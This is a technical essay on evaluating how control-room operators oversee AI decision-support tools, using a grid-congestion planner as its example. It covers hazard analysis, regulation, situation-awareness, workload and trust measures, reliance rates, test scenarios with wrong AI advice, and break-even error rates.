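Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the process it controls. In an example from Thomas (2024), *STPA Introduction*, a spacecraft's legs vibrate as they deploy for landing, and its computer receives the vibration as a signal of touchdown. The computer's rule is correct, but because its model of the situation is wrong, it disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air, and the lander crashes.

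For congestion planning, the loss might be a power cut, and the hazard a line so heavily loaded that the grid could not withstand another failure. GridOptions sends no commands to the grid. The operator is the controller, and the tool affects his model of the grid. STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- **Missing:** the operator orders no reconfiguration although the next day's load will exceed the limit.
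- **Wrong in its context:** the operator orders a recommended configuration that overloads a line under the producers' actual output.
- **Badly timed:** the operator orders a suitable configuration after the load has already passed the limit.
- **Wrong in duration:** the operator keeps a configuration in place after the conditions for which it was suitable have ended.

The analyst turns each of these into a constraint. The second becomes the rule that the operator must not order a configuration that would overload a line under actual output. A loss scenario then explains how someone could break the constraint. In one such scenario, the forecast puts a facility at 0 megawatts while it produces 70, as in the overload that Koster watched. GridOptions then rates a strategy as safe, and nothing on its dashboard shows the discrepancy.

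The test must therefore include a day with an undeclared 70-megawatt producer, and the operators must have the live measurements they normally have. The evaluator records whether they notice the discrepancy before ordering the switching and, if not, whether they reverse the switching before the load reaches 120 percent. The scenario may also lead to a design change, such as Koster's suggestion that software could continuously compare forecasts with measurements to warn the operator earlier.

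An STPA covers only the scenarios its analysts think of. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure that lets reviewers look for gaps. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an evaluator can use it to decide what to test but needs operating records to estimate how often each scenario occurs.

### What regulators require of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. These people must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

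These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

The list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Whether GridOptions qualifies depends on its intended purpose, and a tool that only proposes strategies for the next day is not an obvious case. Leyli-abadi and colleagues named a comprehensive risk assessment, including compliance requirements, as the first step for GridOptions. The list also includes AI that evaluates emergency calls, which describes software like Copenhagen's more directly.

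Article 14 sets no pass marks, so an evaluator has to set them. The evaluator can test whether operators interpret output correctly by requiring them to name the overloaded hours, and whether they can disregard output by including some unsuitable strategies. A working override button is not enough, because operators also need to recognise when to use it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 assists a person, either by supporting perception and analysis (1A) or by helping with decisions (1B). Level 2 is human-AI teaming, in which the person and the AI cooperate on allocated tasks (2A) or adjust the allocation as they collaborate (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation. Viebahn and colleagues place GridOptions in EASA's assistance category, and their description of it matches level 1B.

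EASA's 2024 concept paper on levels 1 and 2 attaches human-factors objectives to this scheme. Explanations should let users judge whether a proposed decision is appropriate, and their timing should suit the urgency of the situation. The teaming objectives include shared situation awareness, proposing alternatives and changing who does what. The concept paper is guidance, and in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of proposed rules for trustworthy AI. None of this binds a grid operator, but the objectives are a useful checklist. The designs by Koster and colleagues, in which operator and software refine a plan together, would bring GridOptions closer to level 2 and make the teaming objectives relevant.

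### Writing the acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion should state the outcome, the time limit, the harm that the organisation will tolerate and the required margin over present practice. For GridOptions, it might contain the following, with invented figures:

- **Outcome:** the number of hours in which any line exceeds its N-1 limit, over 40 congested test days.
- **Time limit:** the operator settles on a strategy within 30 minutes of receiving the results.
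- **Tolerated harm:** no accepted strategy takes a line above 120 percent, and operators accept fewer than 5% of unsuitable strategies.
- **Margin:** at least 20% fewer overloaded hours than the same operators achieve with their present tools.

The choice of outcome measure can determine the result of an evaluation. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. A line at 115% of its limit would fall to about 104% with a 10% reduction and to 92% with a 20% reduction. Both reductions improve average load, but only the larger one ends the overload.

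The margin should be measured against current practice. The 10 to 20% figure is relative to taking no switching measures, but operators already have their own strategies. The developers therefore used those strategies as a benchmark, and report a significant improvement over them without saying how large it was. A study can also measure current practice directly, as Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) did when they had grid operators solve scenarios with and without a recommender. The margin must also be achievable, unlike the gain the Copenhagen trial was designed to detect.

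Checking a limit on harm can take hundreds of test cases. If operators reject all of 60 unsuitable strategies, the true rate of wrong acceptance could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no failures. TenneT had eight users of the tool, so each would have to judge nearly 40 unsuitable strategies, and repeated answers from one person provide less evidence than answers from different people. An organisation that cannot run that many cases should state what rate its test can rule out.

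The criteria also have to be few. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for its evaluation, according to CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results. A broad set of indicators helps explain a result. But if a tool had no effect and each of 62 independent indicators had a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident, at least one would show a false difference 96% of the time. An evaluator who chose the criterion after seeing the results would therefore almost always have a difference to report.

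The organisation should therefore fix the criteria before anyone sees results, as nuclear validation rules require for control rooms. It can set different criteria for different stages. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026), a paper for the grid engineers' association CIGRE, divides the process into specification, offline development and supervised operation, and sets criteria for allowing or prohibiting each transition. The results can serve as evidence in an assurance case.

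### What operator satisfaction hides

GridOptions would have passed if the criterion had been that operators like the tool and find it easy to use. In the evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues, it scored 91.7 out of 100 for usability and 0.0 for workload, the best possible workload score. Both figures came from three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they had excelled in an earlier exercise with the tool.

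All eight users did that exercise, which had 11 small tasks. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The resulting performance score of 90 shows that operators could find their way around the interface, but it does not measure whether they chose good strategies or whether the lines stayed within their limits.

The researchers acknowledge that the tool never offered a less than ideal solution in their test. The test therefore could not reveal wrong acceptance, perhaps the failure on the map with the worst consequences. An operator who approved every strategy at a glance could report low workload and high satisfaction, and would do well until the first bad forecast. The average trust score of 69.2 is equally hard to interpret, because trust is desirable only to the extent that the advice is sound.

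The study was meant as a baseline for comparing later versions of the tool, and its measures suit that purpose. Satisfaction is also worth recording, since operators may stop opening a tool they dislike. But the evidence on control-room tools is often weaker than this. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 studies that addressed situation awareness, trust or explanations. Only 11 involved users in the assessment, and few measured trust rigorously.

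## Measuring situation awareness, workload, trust and reliance

If operators using GridOptions leave as many lines overloaded as they did before, they may have misunderstood the state of the grid, run out of time or accepted bad strategies. Measures of situation awareness, workload, trust and reliance help to tell these explanations apart, but they differ in how much they disturb the work and in what their scores mean.

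### Testing situation awareness with questions

The most direct way to find out what operators know about the process is to ask them and check their answers. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, does this in a simulator. The evaluator freezes the simulation and blanks the screens at a moment the operators cannot predict. The operators answer questions about what they perceived, what it means and what will happen next, and then the simulation resumes. The evaluator compares their answers with the true state of the simulated process or with the judgement of fully informed experts.

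The questions depend on the operation. In *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), an experiment on nuclear plant operation, participants wrote down approximate pressures and temperatures and the positions of switches, then judged the state of the main systems and located the fault. For the overload at TenneT, an evaluator might ask which line is closest to its limit, whether any producer is deviating from its declared output, and which line will pass its limit first. Adding the answers into one score would hide cases where an operator answers correctly about the line but not the producer, and so has noticed the overload without understanding its cause.

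*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as current best practice if evaluators follow the protocol. Operators need three to five practice runs. Each test scenario should have at least two or three freezes, at random moments three to six minutes apart, and none in the first three minutes. A freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Writing the questions takes the most effort because it requires a detailed task analysis for each operation.

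The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures situation awareness while the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. The evaluator asks one question at a time, perhaps through a colleague who plays a caller, and operators can postpone the question until they are ready. The score reflects the accuracy of the answer and the time it takes. Operators who understand the situation can answer faster because they already know the answer or where to look. Because SPAM gives credit for knowing where to find information, it suits grid operators, who work surrounded by screens, better than a memory test does.

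However, SPAM scores also depend on workload, and they miss the busiest moments if operators postpone questions until a quiet one. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports Endsley's meta-analysis comparing SPAM with SAGAT. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM reduced performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found this for SAGAT.

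These figures favour SAGAT, but the evidence for its validity comes from meta-analyses by its inventor. Critics also object that the questions can change what operators know. An operator asked about undeclared output at the first freeze may start looking for it. Evaluators can check for this by running some sessions without freezes and comparing the outcomes. They can still use SPAM where nobody can stop the work.

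### Self-ratings of situation awareness

Self-ratings cost much less, because operators only fill in a short questionnaire after the scenario. The most common is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). It has ten questions about the demands of the situation, the attention the operator could supply and how well the operator understood what was happening. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the overall score:

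awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The score can therefore fall while understanding stays the same. A short version uses one rating from 1 to 7 for each part. An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 2 and supply at 6 scores 5 − (2 − 6) = 9. If demand alone rises to 6, the score drops to 5.

*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) studied people assisting automated vehicles from a distance. Their SART scores fell sharply when a secondary task added load, but did not differ significantly between the scenarios of the main task. The extra load may have reduced the participants' awareness, but a drop in SART scores alone is not enough to establish that.

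Operators also cannot report what they have missed. Someone who does not know that a facility is producing an undeclared 70 megawatts has no reason to rate his awareness low. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) compared SART scores with researchers' classification of whether 30 users of augmented reality were aware of incidents, and found a correlation of only 0.26. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. Endsley argues that this is because self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Confidence is still worth recording alongside answers to test questions, because operators who are wrong but confident are unlikely to check.

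Even a sound measure of situation awareness cannot replace a measure of the outcome, because a tool that improves awareness may leave the result of the work unchanged. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderately positive.

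### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Operators rate each one after the task, and the evaluator converts the ratings to scores from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to bad, so a high score on any scale means a heavier load.

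In the original procedure, which NASA describes in its manual, the overall score is a weighted average. Operators go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight. With invented ratings, the calculation looks like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
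| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 960 |

The weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. The raw score, which leaves out the weights, is 290 ÷ 6, or about 48. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), researchers often use the raw score to save time, and some studies have found that the two scores correlate highly. In *Weight watchers*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2022) criticise the original weighting, which makes operators choose between two scales even if both matter equally. Either score can be reasonable, but the evaluator should choose one before the study and use it throughout.

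NASA-TLX is inexpensive and very widely used. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), Hart, who helped develop the questionnaire, surveyed 550 studies and concluded that it was reasonably easy to use and responded reliably to important experimental changes. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (HRI Scale Database, 2025) is less favourable, rating the questionnaire at 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing such scales.

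Operators complete the questionnaire only after the task, so their ratings may not reflect a hectic ten minutes in an otherwise quiet hour. The overall score can also hide changes in the individual scales. If a tool cut temporal demand in the example from 80 to 40 but raised frustration from 40 to 80, the raw score would stay at 48. Evaluators should therefore report all six scales. Because people use rating scales differently, comparing the same operators with and without the tool is more informative than judging whether 48 is high.

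### Secondary tasks, heart rate and eye movements

A secondary task measures how much spare capacity the main task leaves operators. The evaluator gives them something extra to do, such as answering routine calls, and records how quickly and accurately they do it. Slower or less accurate responses suggest that the main task is taking more of their attention. The measure is easy to use if the extra task is already part of the job. But operators may neglect the main task to keep up, or ignore the extra one, so the evaluator has to tell them which has priority and record performance on both. The extra task also adds to the workload, which is why the remote-assistance experiment could use one to make the work harder.

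Heart measures can track workload continuously without interrupting the operator. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, generally falls as mental workload rises. Average heart rate is less useful because some studies found that it rises under load and others that it falls. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) combined heart rate variability from a wearable sensor with a trust questionnaire, performance scores and NASA-TLX to test a tool that recommends how grid operators should prepare for equipment failures. The study had only one pilot participant, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about the tool's effect.

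Heart measures need special equipment and analysis, and short tasks may end before the signal settles. Stress also affects these measures, so a drop in heart rate variability when several alarms arrive could mean that the operator is thinking hard, is stressed, or both.

Eye trackers record where operators look, how long they look and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen under mental load but also respond to light, so light from control room screens can distort the workload measurement. Trackers need calibration for each person and can be uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

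Gaze data can show whether an operator looked at the live measurements before accepting a strategy, but not whether the operator understood them. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviewed ten studies that compared eye measures with SAGAT or a variant of it. Only four found a significant correlation.

### Why trust questionnaires and behaviour diverge

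A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes and asks operators how far they agree with statements about the tool, such as "the tool is reliable" or "I understand the tool". The score measures an attitude, which has several sources. Wenskovitch and colleagues distinguish a person's general tendency to trust automation, trust that depends on the current circumstances, and trust learned from experience with a system. Asking operators about automation in general before the study and about the tool afterwards helps separate their general tendency from what they learned.

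A trust score does not show whether the tool deserves that trust or what operators do with its advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) found a difference between ratings and behaviour in an online experiment. Participants made an initial decision about whether to land a probe on Mars, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. In one part of the study, with 90 participants, the AI was right in 60% of cases and failed under particular weather conditions. Only some participants received information about the weather and other conditions before deciding.

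Participants with this information followed wrong recommendations less often, though those who had to engage with it most actively still followed about 40% of the wrong recommendations. They did not rate their trust in the AI's capabilities significantly differently from the other participants, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the improvement. The participants were novices working without time pressure, so the size of the effect may be different in a control room.

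Trust is only one reason to follow advice. An operator who doubts a tool may still accept its recommendation because there is no time to work out another, and one who trusts it may check every recommendation because the procedure requires it. Questionnaires also measure general opinion, while operators decide case by case. For example, an operator who has learned that the tool fails in bad weather can reject its advice on stormy days and still rate it well overall.

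### Acting on alerts and staying calm without them

Operators can depend on an alerting tool by acting when it raises an alert and by assuming that all is well when it does not. The engineer Joachim Meyer called the first "compliance" and the second "reliance". His use of "reliance" is narrower than the common one, which covers both.

How operators respond to alerts and how much they rely on the tool when there is no alert need separate measures because different faults affect them. Frequent false alarms give operators a reason to ignore alerts, while missed events give them a reason to keep checking when there is no alert. An operator can therefore ignore many alerts and still depend heavily on the tool to detect problems.

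To measure compliance, the evaluator counts how often operators act on true alerts and how often they act on false ones. To measure behaviour when there is no alert, the evaluator records how often operators check the process themselves and how many events they catch that the tool missed.

The Copenhagen trial included only flagged calls, so it measured only compliance. Dispatchers may have listened less carefully to the other calls once they knew that software was monitoring them too. Their recognition of cardiac arrests on those calls could not have fallen much, because even before they had alerts they rarely recognised the arrests that the model missed. But in an operation where people catch more of what the tool misses, reduced vigilance could cancel much of the tool's benefit.

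### Appropriate reliance as two rates

With a tool that makes recommendations, the simplest measure of reliance is the share that operators follow. But this agreement rate goes up whether they accept good advice or bad. Appropriate reliance requires two rates:

right advice followed = right recommendations followed ÷ all right recommendations

wrong advice rejected = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

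Suppose two crews each handle 200 cases, and the AI's advice is right in 160 and wrong in 40. Assume for now that a crew takes the right action when it rejects wrong advice and a wrong action when it rejects right advice.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 150 of 160 (93.75%) | 140 of 160 (87.5%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 of 40 (50%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Agreement with the tool | 170 of 200 (85%) | 145 of 200 (72.5%) |
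| Correct decisions | 170 of 200 (85%) | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |

Crew A agrees with the tool more often than crew B but makes fewer correct decisions. (Crew A's totals for agreements and correct decisions are both 170 by coincidence.) Crew B rejects ten more right recommendations than crew A, but also 15 more wrong ones. Both crews make more correct decisions than the 160 they would make by always following the AI.

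With so few cases, the difference of five correct decisions could easily be chance. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for crew B's advantage is about −4 to +9 percentage points. The gap in rejecting wrong advice is 37.5 points, with an interval of about 19 to 56. The two rates can therefore show a difference in behaviour that the total of correct decisions is too coarse to show.

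Signal detection theory can show whether crew A is simply more willing to accept advice or is worse at telling right from wrong. The measure of discrimination, d′, is:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Crew A followed 93.75% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, which gives 1.53 − 0 = 1.53. Crew B followed 87.5% and 12.5%, which gives 1.15 − (−1.15) = 2.30, so it is better at telling right advice from wrong. Urging crew A to be more sceptical would not be enough to match crew B, because crew A would reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. It would need better evidence about each recommendation or more skill in judging it.

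The experiment by Srivastava and colleagues shows why the rates should be separate. Information about the conditions had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the 60% accurate AI across all its recommendations, but it had a clear effect on how often they agreed with the wrong ones.

### What the two rates leave open

Which crew does better also depends on the AI's accuracy:

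share of correct decisions = accuracy × right advice followed + (1 − accuracy) × wrong advice rejected

If the crews kept the same rates, crew A would overtake crew B once the AI was right in more than about 86% of cases. At 95% accuracy, crew A would make about 183 correct decisions out of 200, compared with about 175 for crew B. An evaluator who includes extra wrong recommendations in a test therefore has to recalculate the result with the error rate expected in operation.

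The harm from each kind of error matters too. At 95% accuracy, crew A would accept about five wrong recommendations and reject 12 right ones, while crew B would accept one wrong recommendation and reject 24 right ones. Crew B would still be preferable if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is quite possible when bad advice can cause a power cut.

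The assumption about what follows a rejection is also often false. Operators may recognise bad advice without knowing what to do instead. If only half of their justified rejections led to the right action, crew A would make 160 correct decisions and crew B about 158, which reverses their order. Operators may also reject a right recommendation and solve the problem another way. Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that operators can prevent a violation of the grid's limits in more than one way, so they score the operator's action by how long it takes, how much it changes the grid and how far equipment remains outside its limits. Evaluators can use such scores alongside the reliance rates to credit operators for good solutions the tool did not suggest.

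Agreement also does not prove that the advice influenced the operator, who might have made the same decision without it. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recorded a decision before and after each recommendation. In the part of their study where the AI was always right, final agreement with the AI averaged around 90% whether or not participants had information about the conditions. But participants without that information relied on it more, changing their initial decisions to match the AI's more often.

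However, asking operators for an initial decision changes the workflow. Operators who must commit first may think harder than they normally would, or become reluctant to change their minds. The evaluator can limit this by asking for initial decisions in only some scenarios and checking whether outcomes differ from those in the other scenarios.

### Choosing a small set of measures

The evaluator can start with the outcome in the acceptance criteria and add only measures that would distinguish between likely explanations for that outcome. In the GridOptions scenario with an undeclared 70-megawatt producer, the outcome is the number of overloaded hours. Reasonable additions would be the two reliance rates, SAGAT questions about the cause of the overload, and the six NASA-TLX ratings.

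If operators accept an unsuitable strategy and do not know about the producer, they probably lacked the information or overlooked it. The developers could then make the discrepancy easier to see. If operators know about the producer but accept the strategy anyway, they may have had no time to find an alternative, and a high rating for temporal demand would support that explanation. If they reject the strategy and the line still overloads, the problem is probably their alternative or how colleagues carried it out.

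Other measures are worth adding when they can help answer a remaining question. Eye tracking can show whether operators who missed the discrepancy had looked at the measurement. Heart rate variability can help locate a peak in workload that a rating after the scenario would not show. A trust questionnaire may explain why operators never open the tool. As with the acceptance criteria, the evaluator should decide in advance what each measure is for.

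Operators can perform worse when their workload falls. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, a study of production lines, observed that workload fell as automation increased, but so did operators' ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations. In the Mars experiment, information about the conditions raised mental demand and effort but helped participants reject wrong advice. Some of the work that a tool removes may be the checking that makes the operator useful. It therefore makes more sense to set an upper limit on workload than to aim for the lowest score, as long as the limit leaves operators enough capacity for an emergency.

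Higher trust can also be harmful. If a more polished display persuaded crew B to behave like crew A, crew B's trust ratings would probably rise. But the AI would still be wrong in one case out of five, so the crew would accept 20 wrong recommendations instead of five. More trust helps only if operators have been rejecting good advice and can accept more of it without also accepting more bad advice.

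## Choosing test scenarios, including those in which the AI is wrong

A test can show whether operators reject bad advice only if some of the advice is bad, and in the usability study of GridOptions none was. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check effectively whether the person will do so. They also often overlook the opposite mistake, in which a person overrules the machine when it is right.

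### What an average over typical days hides

If an evaluator tests GridOptions on 40 past days drawn at random, most will be easy days on which its advice is right, because most days are. The table divides all days into four kinds and gives invented figures for how the tool changes the share of days on which operators choose a suitable plan.

| Kind of day | Share of days | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|
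| Easy, advice right | 88% | +9 points |
| Hard, advice right | 8% | +21 points |
| Easy, advice wrong | 2% | −10 points |
| Hard, advice wrong | 2% | −50 points |
| All days | 100% | +8.4 points |

If operators working alone would choose a suitable plan on 70% of the hard days when the tool's advice is wrong, they choose one on only 20% of those days with the tool, even though the average looks like a clear success. Those may also be the days when a bad plan causes a power cut.

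The random sample of 40 days could easily miss the problem, because it has a 45% chance (0.98^40) of containing no hard day with wrong advice, and a single such day would be weak evidence.

The evaluator should therefore choose scenarios deliberately, perhaps ten of each kind, and report the result for each kind separately. A plain average over those 40 scenarios would be −7.5 points, which is also misleading, because the advice would be wrong in half of them instead of 4%. To get an overall estimate, the evaluator has to weight each result by how often that kind of day occurs, which can be taken from component tests on past data.

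### Sampling by difficulty and by the quality of the advice

The table has two axes, the difficulty of the situation and the quality of the AI's output. They need to be separate because the same cases are not always hard for both people and software. The evaluator can judge difficulty independently of the AI, for example by how often operators solve a scenario with their current tools.

Advice can also be mediocre, which makes it harder to judge than plainly good or bad advice. For GridOptions, the scenarios might look like this:

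| | Good advice | Mediocre advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet day** | The tool correctly shows that no switching is needed | The tool recommends switching that does no harm but is unnecessary | The tool misses an overload because the forecast is out of date |
| **Congested day** | The strategy ends every overload | The strategy shortens an overload without ending it | The strategy moves the overload to another line |
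| **Congested day with an undeclared producer** | The strategy leaves enough room for the extra power | The strategy works until the producer reaches full output | The strategy overloads a line as soon as the operator applies it |

An evaluator can put more scenarios into the cells where the hazard analysis found the worst losses. But the set still has to include difficult conditions in which the AI's advice is good, because otherwise operators who reject everything unusual would appear to have excellent judgement.

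### The 2025 nursing study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how people respond to AI output of varying quality. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The figures below come from their own account of the experiment, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), unless another source is named.

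The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not. All cases came with a display of the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The participants worked under four conditions:

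- without AI
- with a percentage from the AI predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants performed 53 to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. A loss of 100% therefore equals the whole difference they normally made between the two groups of patients. It does not mean that every participant was wrong.

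Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo told the university overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Performance fell sharply even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that showing the evidence beside a recommendation will protect operators when the recommendation is wrong.

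Further analysis suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. The researchers think the predictions changed how participants assessed the patients. They do not think participants were careless or had knowingly left the decision to the AI.

Testing the participants and the algorithm separately would have suggested that they would work well together, because the algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the two failure rates to show what an evaluator might expect from such a pair. If a person is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 60% of the time, both fail in only 8% of cases (0.20 × 0.40). This assumes that their errors are independent, but in the nursing study misleading predictions led participants to misjudge cases they handled well alone. If the person's failure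 rate rose from 20% to 50% whenever the AI was wrong, the pair would fail in 20% of all cases (0.50 × 0.40), the same as the person alone, even if the person never rejected correct advice.

### Joint Activity Testing

The study used Joint Activity Testing, a method that the Ohio State group has been developing since 2020. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes how the method examines the joint performance of people and machine as the challenge increases. The evaluator chooses a measure of performance and one of challenge, prepares cases that range from easy to very demanding, and has people work through them with and without the tool. In the nursing study, an important part of the challenge was how misleading the prediction was.

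The evaluator then plots joint performance against challenge. The graph can show whether a workflow gets gradually worse or does well up to a point and then collapses, even if the average is the same in both cases. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry, calls such a collapse brittleness.

Morey and Rayo also intend the graphs to help evaluators anticipate untested situations. A steady decline is a reason to expect further decline on harder cases. But the graphs can't reveal a different kind of fault, such as a server that fails under load, unless the test cases included something like it.

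The researchers derived two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work from the nursing study, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Organisations should evaluate people and AI together, and should do so with AI performance that ranges from strong to weak. In their article for AI Frontiers, the researchers add that correcting each fault found in testing is not enough, because every test misses some faults and a correction can introduce new ones. They want evaluations to help professionals recognise unexpected failures and recover from them. To apply this, an evaluator should let a scenario continue after the operator accepts bad advice, and record when the operator notices and whether the correction comes in time.

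The method takes considerable planning and expertise, so its developers are working on software and a guide to simplified analysis. They want organisations to be able to use it earlier, while changes to a tool are still cheap.

### From students and short cases to experienced crews

Most participants were undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much experience protects people from misleading predictions. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

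Some evidence suggests that experience helps people resist wrong AI advice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites a study in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds with AI advice. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced their accuracy, but those with longer work experience were less susceptible.

Short cases could exaggerate the harm from a wrong prediction, because a nurse on a ward may discover the error by examining the patient, remembering the last shift or waiting for the next reading. They could also understate it, because ten cases cannot reproduce the effect of months in which the advice has nearly always been right. Colleagues may not be an independent check. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that a systematically flawed AI can lead several operators into the same error.

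Testing qualified people in a realistic simulator removes only some of this doubt. Newman and Foyle (2003), in *Test Scenarios for Rare Events*, compare how pilots responded when a head-up display, which projects flight guidance onto the view ahead, did not line up with the real runway or scene. In a simulator, all the pilots ignored the display and flew by what they saw outside. In real flight, a faulty gyroscope caused a similar misalignment, and the pilot followed the display into a hazardous situation. Pilots did the same in a later flight study when researchers deliberately misaligned the gyroscope. The tasks and displays differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that operators may depend on a tool more in service than in a test.

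The nursing results are a good reason to test for the same pattern elsewhere, but the size of the effects is specific to those participants, cases and displays, so evaluators have to measure it again in their own control room.

### The error rate at which a tool stops helping

Once the evaluator has measured the effect of right and wrong advice separately, a short calculation gives the highest error rate at which the tool is still worth having. Suppose it adds 10 points to the share of suitable decisions when it is right and costs 30 points when it is wrong. These are also the averages for right and wrong advice in the table of days above. If p is the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, its overall effect is:

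effect = 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p

The effect is zero when p is 25%, so the tool helps only if it is wrong in fewer than a quarter of cases. In general:

break-even error rate = gain when right ÷ (gain when right + loss when wrong)

At the 4% error rate in the table, the tool is far below its limit. But this calculation counts every decision equally. If a decision lost to wrong advice does more harm than a decision gained from right advice prevents, the evaluator has to multiply the loss by the ratio of the two harms:

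| Harm per decision lost, relative to harm prevented per decision gained | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| One third | 50% |
| Equal | 25% |
| 3 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 3.2% |

A tool that is wrong in 4% of cases would still be worthwhile at a harm ratio of three but not at ten, because the limit for this tool is eight. The ratio can also be below one, for example if right advice prevents power cuts and wrong advice leads only to some unnecessary switching. The organisation should decide on the ratio when it sets its acceptance criteria.

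The loss is usually the less certain of the two effects, because the evaluator has fewer cases with wrong advice. If its plausible range is 15 to 45 points, the break-even rate with equal harms ranges from 40% down to 18%. The loss also depends on when the tool fails. In the table, half of the days with wrong advice are hard. If three quarters were hard, the average loss would rise from 30 to 40 points and the break-even rate would fall from 25% to 20%.

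The percentages from the nursing study describe the most correct and the most misleading predictions, but many of a tool's outputs will fall in between, so the percentages are not suitable for this formula.

Before any operators are available, a simple model can provide a first estimate. Tajima calculates the error rate of person and AI together as:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − H)

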